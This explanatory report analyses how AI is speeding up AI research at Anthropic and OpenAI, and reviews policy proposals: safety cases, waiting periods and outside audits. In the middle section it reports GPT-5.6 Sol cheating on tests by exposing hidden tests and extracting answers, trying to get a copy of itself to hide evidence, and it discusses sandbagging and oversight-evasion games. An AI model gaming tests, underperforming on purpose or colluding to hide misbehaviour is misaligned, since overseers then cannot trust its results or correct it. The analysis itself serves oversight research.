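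A pace 1.9 times the old one is an increase of 0.9. Applying that 80% to the increase gives 0.72, so AI alone would have raised the pace to 1.72 times its old level. The table shows the same calculation for the ends of METR's 95% range and for other shares.

| Total acceleration | 60% due to AI | 80% due to AI | 100% due to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| 1.9 times | 1.5 | 1.7 | 1.9 |
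| 2.8 times | 2.1 | 2.4 | 2.8 |

*Pace that AI alone would have produced, as a multiple of the pace before October 2025.*

On the central estimates, Anthropic was close to its threshold but had not crossed it. If AI's share was 80%, total acceleration would have to reach 2.25 times before AI's part alone doubled the pace, which is well inside METR's range. The calculation also assumes that the causes' effects add together. If they multiply instead, AI's part comes to about 1.67 times.

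Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not present this as its official finding, read the report differently. Mowshowitz quotes her as saying it "looks like" Anthropic had already crossed the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Her reading is reasonable if METR's headline figure of "around twice" counts in full, but harder to support if only the part due to AI counts. Applying a threshold that depends on telling 1.7 from 2 requires better data than anyone has published, and METR says both its own researchers and Anthropic's are very unsure how to interpret the internal evidence.

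### Share of work, productivity and speed

In September 2026 Anthropic published another measure, its R&D Automation Index. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the index uses Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without human involvement. At AL3, AI does large portions of a task under close direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic rated its own work using Slack messages and other internal documents.

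By that rating, Claude led 26% of AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) also reports that no measured area was fully autonomous.

It is tempting to read 26% as a speed-up of 26%, or as a quarter of the way to full automation, but it is neither. Suppose that AI took 26% of the work off people's hands completely, and that everything else took as long as before. Projects would then need 74% of the time, a speed-up of 1.35 times. Now suppose that people also did another 64% of the work twice as fast with AI's help. The time needed would fall to

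0.64 / 2 + 0.10 = 0.42

of what it was, a speed-up of 2.4 times. Both cases have the same 26% at AL4 and the same 90% at AL3 or above. The index cannot tell them apart, because it records who does the work and not how long it takes.

In informal Slack polls in October, employees who used the most capable internal model estimated their individual productivity at about 12 times what it would have been without AI. That was twice the gain they had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR considered the polls very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers and one person's gain does not carry over to the whole company.

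The gap between 12 and 1.9 is less strange than it looks. A twelvefold increase in labour does nothing to the supply of compute for experiments. If labour counts for a third of research input, as AI companies' spending suggests, the increase in input is

12^(1/3) ≈ 2.3 times

If labour counts for 78%, as the interviews with researchers about a compute shortage implied, the increase is almost sevenfold. The measured acceleration is much closer to the first figure. Either compute matters a great deal or the employees overestimated their own gains, quite possibly both.

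More output can also go into work that does little to speed up progress. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In April, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of software errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge thought the job would have taken a person four years, but nobody would have spent that long on it. A reader commenting on Redwood Research's blog gives a related reason for caution. AI reduces the effort of coding more than that of other work, so people with AI produce more code than people who had simply become faster at everything.

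Bottlenecks widen the gap further. When Anthropic's staff began to produce more code, human review became the slow step, and they now have more new ideas than they can pursue. Like the other measures of activity, the company's count of about 30,000 AI agents at work at any one time in August does not show how much sooner the next model will be ready.

Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolates from the index to forecast that Claude will lead Anthropic's research by mid-2027, with something near full automation by the end of that year. The index had risen from almost nothing to 26% in six months. His forecast assumes that the remaining work is no harder to hand over than the work already handed over.

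### Anthropic's tests of research skill

Anthropic gives its models research tasks to find out what they can do by themselves. With each release, it asks the model to speed up code that trains a small AI system, without breaking the code. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. Anthropic cautions that these multiples depend on how much room for improvement the original code leaves, so they should not be read as speed-ups of real training.

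Anthropic also tested its models' research judgement. It found 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed its models the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. A separate Claude model, which could see how the session ended, then judged whether the researcher's next step or the tested model's suggestion was better. Opus 4.5 won 51% of these comparisons and Mythos Preview won 64%. But in another 127 moments, when the researcher's next step had been strong, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time.

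Anthropic has also tested AI on a whole research project. It asked a group of Claude agents to find ways for a weak AI model to supervise the training of a stronger one. It measured the share they closed of the performance gap between the weak supervisor and a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97%, after 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of compute. People had chosen the problem and the scoring rule, and the result did not carry over cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells.

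In all of these tests, someone other than the model defined the problem, so the results are strong evidence that models can carry out research but much weaker evidence that they can decide what to research.

### Research questions with no score

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) designed a test without a fixed score. They took the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public, so an agent could not look up the answers. To write its own paper on each question, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model access, further credit for experiments and access to the open web. The original researchers, who had spent months on the same questions, then graded the agent's papers as they would conference submissions.

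One question was how the personas that language models adopt are structured and how well people can control them. The other was how to detect when the input data for a tabular model no longer resemble its training data. The reviewers gave the agent's papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

The agent did all the engineering. It reviewed the literature, repaired failing machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced finished documents. The people running the test had to fix one software bug, and later extended the deadline by 24 hours and asked for more readable drafts. Nine of the eleven colleagues who made a prediction beforehand had expected the agent to get stuck on errors it could not resolve.

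The research itself failed in the same way in both runs. The agent began with ideas much like those of the human researchers, tested them on small or artificial datasets, and gave them up too early. For the paper on personas, it had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. It left more than half of its model budget unspent in each run.

The agent also had AI reviewers, which found many of the faults that the experts later found. The agent's own reviewer never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision, and the agent responded by adding caveats and narrowing its claims rather than rethinking the work. Kirgis and colleagues cannot tell whether AI reviewers can recognise good research, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate. If they can, a developer could use their verdicts as a training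 signal, and the weakness might then disappear quickly.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. A repeat of one experiment, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different supporting software, showed nearly all the same faults, so neither the model nor the software seems to have been the main cause. Both models are now some way behind the best, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to test newer ones.

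The result's implications for self-amplifying gains depend on how much of AI research is open-ended. Kirgis and colleagues say they do not know how much progress at leading companies comes from such work rather than from steadily improving a known score. Anthropic argues that most progress is incremental: researchers make something larger, see what breaks, fix it and try again. If that is right, an agent that would fail as an independent scientist could still greatly speed up its developer's research, which is also what METR found. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI helps mainly as an assistant and has so far made few fully autonomous contributions.

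### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

Models can cheat on longer tasks with automatic scoring, as METR found when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol before the model's release in the summer of 2026. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same set-up. In one task, its draft answers contained hidden code that revealed the secret tests, and in another it extracted the source code that contained the expected answer. METR (2026) calculated the model's 50% time horizon in three ways.

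| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | not given |

The highest time-horizon estimate is about 24 times the lowest. If time horizons double every four months, that gap equals a year and a half of progress. The top of the middle range is more than five years of full-time human work. Excluding attempts that involved cheating left no data for several of the longest tasks, which are the most informative for a model this capable.

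METR did not regard any of the three numbers as robust. Counting a cheat as a success credits the model with work it did not do. It makes sense to count cheats as failures when judging whether the work is usable, but the model might have been able to solve some of those tasks without cheating.

METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol would not make fully automated AI research possible and was below OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. It based this on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend, which together suggested that the model was not far beyond its rivals. This judgement is sensible for one model, but trend evidence is least useful for a model that departs from the trend, which is the case the threshold is meant to catch. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) went further and put all three models in the GPT-5.6 family below High.

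### Models that recognise a test

METR also saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about its test environment. A model that can tell a test from real work might behave differently in the two. When testing for a capability threshold, the danger is sandbagging, where a model deliberately does worse than it can. Sandbagging is harder to spot than cheating because it makes the model look safe instead of producing a suspiciously good result.

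METR was somewhat reassured by how openly the model misbehaved, because if OpenAI's monitoring caught cheating and attempts to hide it, it would probably also catch something worse. OpenAI had reported cases in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR would worry more about a later model that misbehaved far less, because developers might have trained it to avoid detection. METR does not think testing before release can resolve this concern, because an outsider would need deep access to the developer's systems.

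Developers cannot rely on hiding the test from the model either. Kirgis and colleagues told their agent that they were evaluating it, partly because they thought hiding this from capable models was becoming impractical. Records of ordinary work, like those behind Anthropic's automation index, are less likely to be distorted by a model holding back, although a model could in principle do so there too.

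### Evidence that the companies control

Most of the data on these thresholds comes from the companies whose models are under review. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the claims about automated research in Anthropic's February Risk Report and found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a staff survey with few respondents and coarse answer options, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". It also overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before being able to automate all of it.

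METR nevertheless agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low, because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests. It expected Anthropic to revise the report to reflect its comments.

Anthropic acknowledges weaknesses in the automation index. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* mentions the lack of a standard method, which makes it hard to compare companies, and the risk of using AI to evaluate work that AI has done. Anthropic wants other developers to publish similar figures regularly, so that at least the changes over time would be visible.

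A more basic complaint is that OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 named outside evaluators for biological risks, cyber attacks and sandbagging, but none for self-improvement. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, an online essay, makes this point and calls for independent bodies to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. METR's work on GPT-5.6 Sol was a partial step towards this, though a confidentiality agreement gave OpenAI the right to review the text. METR says the review changed none of its conclusions, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked any that depended on private information. It also says the public should not treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

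A system card can leave out evidence that bears directly on the threshold. Kirgis and colleagues note that OpenAI advertised that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped with the later training of a smaller model, Luna, and saved researchers several weeks. The 81-page system card does not mention this. One such saving does not put a model at High, because that threshold concerns the work of every researcher in the company, but readers would need this kind of evidence to check OpenAI's finding about the threshold.

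Anthropic gave METR far more access and then removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the decision in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He acknowledged that the cuts make METR's work harder for others to check. But he argued that explaining what drives the speed-up would reveal commercially sensitive information and show other developers how to go faster, increasing the risk METR was worried about. This is a strong argument for withholding research methods, but a weaker one for withholding overall figures, such as the share of the research budget spent on running AI agents.

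McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions, including that the pace could increase further. He promised a report within weeks on Anthropic's own analysis and on where the company stands against its threshold.

### Tests that finish after the acceleration begins

A condition that requires sustained acceleration cannot give a warning before the acceleration starts. If Anthropic waited for six months of progress at twice the old pace, it would have made a year's worth of progress before it could confirm the acceleration. OpenAI's speed test would allow even more progress before confirmation, because three months at five times the 2024 pace would contain 15 months' worth of progress.

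The reviews also take time, and newer models can arrive before they are finished. Anthropic's February Risk Report covered only Opus 4.6 and less capable models, and METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that neither the report nor the review applies to Mythos Preview. When the review appeared in May, Anthropic had been using that stronger model for at least a month. During METR's 11 weeks at the company in the autumn, one new model finished training in August or September, and another in September or October.

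Outside experts had expected less acceleration. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected a substantial speed-up, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted one of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. METR found no sign of a bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but it was not confident in this because its understanding of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it learned more.

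Tests of skill, if they are hard enough, can give earlier warning than measurements of how much AI speeds up research. A model that could produce a publishable answer to an unpublished research question would be a warning even if it had not yet sped up any research. In its May review, METR asked Anthropic to report more of this early evidence. Anthropic already produces some, including forecasts of a future model's scores that it showed METR in the autumn. If the company published such forecasts before training began, outsiders could see how far each new model exceeded them.

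## Proposals to require a safety argument before training or use

AI companies test their models against thresholds they set themselves, often when the models are already being used for research. Several proposals would instead require a developer to give a safety argument before training or using a model. The proposals differ on what the argument should show, and few address how large the next gain in capability will be.

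### The Compton constant

In May 2025 the physicist Max Tegmark, who had earlier written about collider risks with Nick Bostrom, urged AI companies to follow the Manhattan Project and calculate the danger before releasing a superintelligent system. The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025) quotes him as saying that companies "have to calculate the percentage". He wanted a figure for what he calls the Compton constant, the probability that people lose control of such a system. (The name refers to Arthur Compton's supposed limit of three in a million, which the newspaper gives as one in three million and Tegmark's own paper as 30 in a million.)

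*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) models whether a weaker, trusted AI can supervise a stronger, untrusted one. This question is narrower than the claim Tegmark draws from the paper, which is that a highly advanced AI has, by his calculations, a 90% chance of being an existential threat. Language models played four games between a "Guard", which tries to keep control, and a "Houdini", which tries to evade it. In one game, Houdini hides a flaw in a computer program and the Guard inspects the code. In another, Houdini plays an AI that wants to escape from a fictional company, and a third model narrates the story and decides whether it got out.

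The results gave each model a rating of the kind chess players have, called an Elo rating. If the Guard's rating is G and Houdini's is H, then

chance that the Guard wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

Engels and colleagues plotted each model's skill at a game against a general rating of its ability, then extended the lines to a system 400 points above its overseer on that general rating. A Guard, the player in the overseer's role, wins one game in eleven when its skill rating for the game is 400 points below its opponent's.

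Oversight can also proceed in steps, with each Guard supervising a slightly stronger model that becomes the next Guard. Every step has to succeed, so the probabilities multiply. Suppose a Guard beats an equally able Houdini ten times in eleven, each point of general ability adds one point of skill, and the target model is 400 points ahead of the first Guard. Supervising the target directly succeeds half the time. With two steps of 200 points, each succeeds 76% of the time and both succeed 58% of the time. Using three equal steps instead lowers the overall success rate to 56%.

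Oversight with the best number of steps succeeded in 9.4% of cases in the escape game, 10.0% in the code game, 13.5% in the party game Mafia and 51.7% in a debate, where a judge who guessed would score 50%. The reported 90% matches the failure rate in the first two games. If it comes from those games, it depends on the choice of game, the 400-point gap and the straight lines.

The code game shows how fragile the extrapolation is. Stronger Houdinis were more likely to produce a flaw that worked, but they did not hide their flaws any better. Their advantage should stop growing once nearly all of them produce working flaws, yet the calculation assumes that it never levels off. According to the paper, its method would estimate the probability of losing control once someone had applied it to more realistic settings, which is a more modest claim than the one in the newspaper.

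The model also does not measure self-amplifying gains. The 400-point gap is an input, and the formula gives the same answer whether people built the stronger system over ten years or an AI built it over a weekend. Speed comes up only in a closing remark about repeated risks. If each new system carries a 1% chance of permanent loss of control and one arrives every three months, the chance of still being in control falls to 50% after about 17 years, or after less than six years if one arrives every month.

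An obvious objection to calculating the probability of losing control is that the result would be falsely precise. According to the paper, experts' estimates range from negligible to well above 10%, and four simple games can hardly settle the matter. The comparison with aviation, where American rules require a fatality rate below one in 100,000 per hour, doesn't help much, because aviation has decades of flights to count. Tegmark's reply is that a figure agreed by several companies would create the political will for global safety rules. Publishing the calculation would at least let others criticise its assumptions, but a low number could just as easily be used to justify proceeding, and it would still leave out the chance that the argument behind it was wrong.

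### Going ahead with an inconclusive answer

In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Häggström (2025) discusses what developers do when their safety analysis is incomplete. He compares OpenAI's GPT-4 report with the 1946 report on whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere, which ends by calling further work "highly desirable". OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 was probably not yet able to copy itself and gather resources, but added that "further research is needed to fully characterize these risks". It released the model anyway, and Häggström sees the same pattern in the decision to go ahead with the Trinity test.

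The chronology does not quite work, since the ignition report is dated thirteen months after the Trinity test. The two caveats also qualify different kinds of evidence. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller compared an exaggerated energy gain with the energy loss and found a margin of safety. OpenAI tested what one model could do but had no worst case to compare the result with, so its caveat had to cover much more uncertainty.

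Häggström's stronger point is that small risks add up over repeated releases. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said he would accept a 2% risk of extinction from continued AI development. If a company accepted that risk with each release, extinction would be more likely than survival after 35 releases. Häggström thinks developers should have to demonstrate that the risk is small before deployment. He doubts that testing can do this, because developers can rely on the results only if they already trust the model not to sandbag (deliberately underperform), and the tests are meant to establish whether the model can be trusted.

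### OpenAI's safety cases for training

A safety case does not have to produce a probability. Aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases, and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) argued that they could also help govern advanced AI. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines them as arguments about deployment, but on 28 September 2026 OpenAI proposed making the argument earlier, at the training stage.

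OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes requiring companies to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability.

The fullest press account, 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, lists what the documents must cover. The developer must show how it keeps the model from learning bad behaviour, for example by finding and fixing tasks a model could pass by cheating. It must also show that the training environment keeps the model confined and that monitoring will catch known kinds of misbehaviour. If staff do not acknowledge a high-priority alert in time, the training run pauses automatically.

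Someone from another team then looks for flaws in the argument and writes a dissenting report, which the training team has to answer. Senior leaders, including a head of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, review the result, and any one of them can veto the run. Auditors and internal oversight bodies, such as the company's Safety and Security Committee, get access to the documents.

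None of these requirements concerns the size of capability gains. A training run could meet all of them and still produce a model that halves the time needed to develop the next one. One provision does cover the use of models to develop other models. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a developer should be able to trace every later use of a misaligned model, such as generating training data or grading other models, so that it can undo the effects. This would help prevent a misaligned model from corrupting its successors, but it would not stop an aligned model from speeding up the development of later ones.

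OpenAI had already done something similar in August. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that the company held back its largest planned run while it collected evidence of alignment from smaller runs. Fermi used small test piles in a similar way, but OpenAI has no formula like his for predicting the large case from the small one.

By November OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review before employees start using a research model, and another before release. The first review matters more for self-amplifying gains, because the loop starts with internal use. But such a review can miss a lot. According to the July post *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, when OpenAI gave some employees a model trained for long tasks, the model failed in ways that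 none of the existing tests had captured. The company paused access, built new tests from the failures and restored limited use. It therefore handles unforeseen problems by widening access in steps, which works only if the first failures are small enough to recover from.

The other weakness is that the company approves its own case. The reviewers named in the proposal all work for the developer, which loses time and money if they stop a run. A single veto and a compulsory dissent are sensible protections against carelessness, and OpenAI would also hold senior managers accountable for the case in their performance reviews. These measures protect less well against a mistake that everyone at the company shares. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, was unsure the plan would be enough but thought that, if fully implemented, it would put the industry "miles ahead" of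 where it stood.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) points out that control techniques, which aim to keep even an untrustworthy model from doing harm, do not show when the risks of automated research have become excessive. Better reviewers would not fill this gap. A developer could keep passing its containment checks while the research sped up.

### Outside evaluation and the law

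In a September 2026 paper, Chan and 21 colleagues, including OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic, want governments to consider requiring standard reports from AI companies. Companies would give officials and auditors the numbers needed to estimate the danger of an intelligence explosion, but would not have to prove that one cannot happen. Some of these numbers bear on whether an explosion is possible, such as how much compute limits and long training runs slow research. Others would help detect one that had begun, such as the share of research contributions that AI systems produce. Companies would also report how they decide to expand internal use of their models, and any incidents involving internal models.

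Accredited auditors or public bodies could evaluate a company's AI system before the company uses it internally, or they could work inside the company permanently, as American nuclear inspectors do at power plants. Chan and colleagues also suggest giving authorities ways to pause particular research workloads in data centres, and running some evaluations on networks with no outside connection.

This answers the objection about self-approval but raises the question of who would check the regulator. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) quotes the entrepreneur Brivael Le Pogam's criticism of a similar plan from Anthropic's chief executive. He complained that the plan didn't specify who would check the officials, and that rules written around the largest laboratories would let them shut out newcomers. Chan and colleagues accept part of this criticism. They warn that a badly designed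 power could let a government slow every company except a favoured one, and they would apply the strictest duties only to companies at the frontier or above some threshold of research capability. A reporting requirement carries less risk of favouritism than a power to halt work, which is a good reason to start with reporting.

Existing law requires much less. Chan and colleagues cite California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. They judge that current reporting rules either do not adequately cover internal research or do not specify which indicators companies must report.

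OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets out how the company interprets its duties in California and the EU. Its risk procedures apply to released models and, only "in some cases", to internal ones, where the concern is that a model might circumvent oversight. That concern would not cover a model that doubled the pace of research without circumventing oversight. OpenAI says its internal practices already go beyond what the law requires. On this evidence, a developer in any of the three places can use a new model to help develop its successor without first showing that the resulting gains will stay limited.

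OpenAI and Anthropic have both asked for stricter rules. OpenAI's *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) called for mandatory national requirements based on capability. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, set out five principles for legislation. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), Amodei would extend risk assessment to internal training and use, and have public agencies or licensed third parties do the testing.

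### Speed limits

Amodei's fourth principle is a speed limit that would make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to improve future ones. The rule requires no estimate of k or forecast of what the model will do, and an inspector could use a calendar and the company's usage records to check compliance.

Freedom Bunker reports that Amodei compares the waiting period to a reactor's control rod. The waiting period is closer to delayed neutrons, because it lengthens the generation time without changing the multiplication factor k, whereas a control rod lowers k by absorbing neutrons. Feedback above the threshold would still grow, but more slowly, and people would have time to study each model before it helped build the next. The company's older models could continue doing research during the wait.

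The formula for growth with a minimum cycle length shows what the wait would achieve. The table assumes that each new model at most doubles capability.

| Waiting period | Most growth in a year if training takes no time | Most growth in a year if training takes three months |
|---|---|---|
| None | no limit | 16 times |
| 14 days | 67 million times | 8 times |
| 60 days | 64 times | 4 times |
| 90 days | 16 times | 4 times |

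*Calculated from the number of complete cycles that fit into 365 days.*

As long as training takes months, the wait changes fairly little. It is mainly insurance in case training becomes very fast. The 14-day row corresponds to Anthropic's own version, which InfoCom describes as a planned trial and Freedom Bunker as a rule already in force. That version exempts safety research, which could still lead to more capable models. A legal waiting period would have a similar gap if it covered newly trained models but not improvements to the software around an old one.

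The table assumes that each gain is a doubling, but a waiting period doesn't limit the size of gains, so a regulator would need to limit that too. Chan and colleagues suggest limiting how far capabilities can increase within a given time. Amodei's fifth principle would let authorities block training or use when a model's capabilities passed certain levels without a matching improvement in safeguards.

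Any such cap needs a measure of capability. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published hours after Amodei's essay, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argue for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI would set capability thresholds using several tests, mainly perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Before a model passed each threshold, the company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate.

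Perplexity is calculated directly from the loss, so developers can predict it before training. But a model's abilities can jump even while its perplexity improves smoothly. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories and do not capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. The figures OpenAI has published come from its internal code, so outsiders cannot verify them. A developer could therefore stay under a perplexity limit and still make large gains in research ability.

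Direct tests of ability would avoid this, but they can be run only once a model exists. A cap on gains and a waiting period therefore work better together. The waiting period keeps the new model out of research while testers check whether it exceeds the cap.

### The cost of delay

Anthropic voluntarily postponed the start of pretraining for its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* quotes Amodei as calling six weeks "very substantial" when leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Google, by contrast, released four models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker.

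In the same account, Amodei estimates that the American lead over China is rarely more than six to 12 months. If each legal waiting period set American developers back by its full length, two or three of them would use up a six-month lead. The actual setback should be smaller, because staff and older models would keep working during the wait. Waiting also postpones medical and other benefits, which Chan and colleagues say policymakers should weigh against the risks.

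The companies reply that a rule binding everyone removes most of the competitive penalty. OpenAI complains that it paused training without knowing whether other laboratories followed comparable standards, and Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI plans to found a joint standards body with Google and Anthropic by early 2027. But InfoCom notes that OpenAI's essay leaves open how anyone would enforce the limits. Amodei relies on tighter export controls to preserve enough of a lead over China to allow time for caution. That may work for a while, but limiting the pace of AI development in one country cannot bound self-amplifying gains elsewhere.

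Others think that slowing down does not go far enough. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control. Amodei answers that a halt is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build such systems first and because he believes it is possible to build them safely. A ban would also need a test for which systems are too powerful to control, and someone would have to apply it before the system existed.
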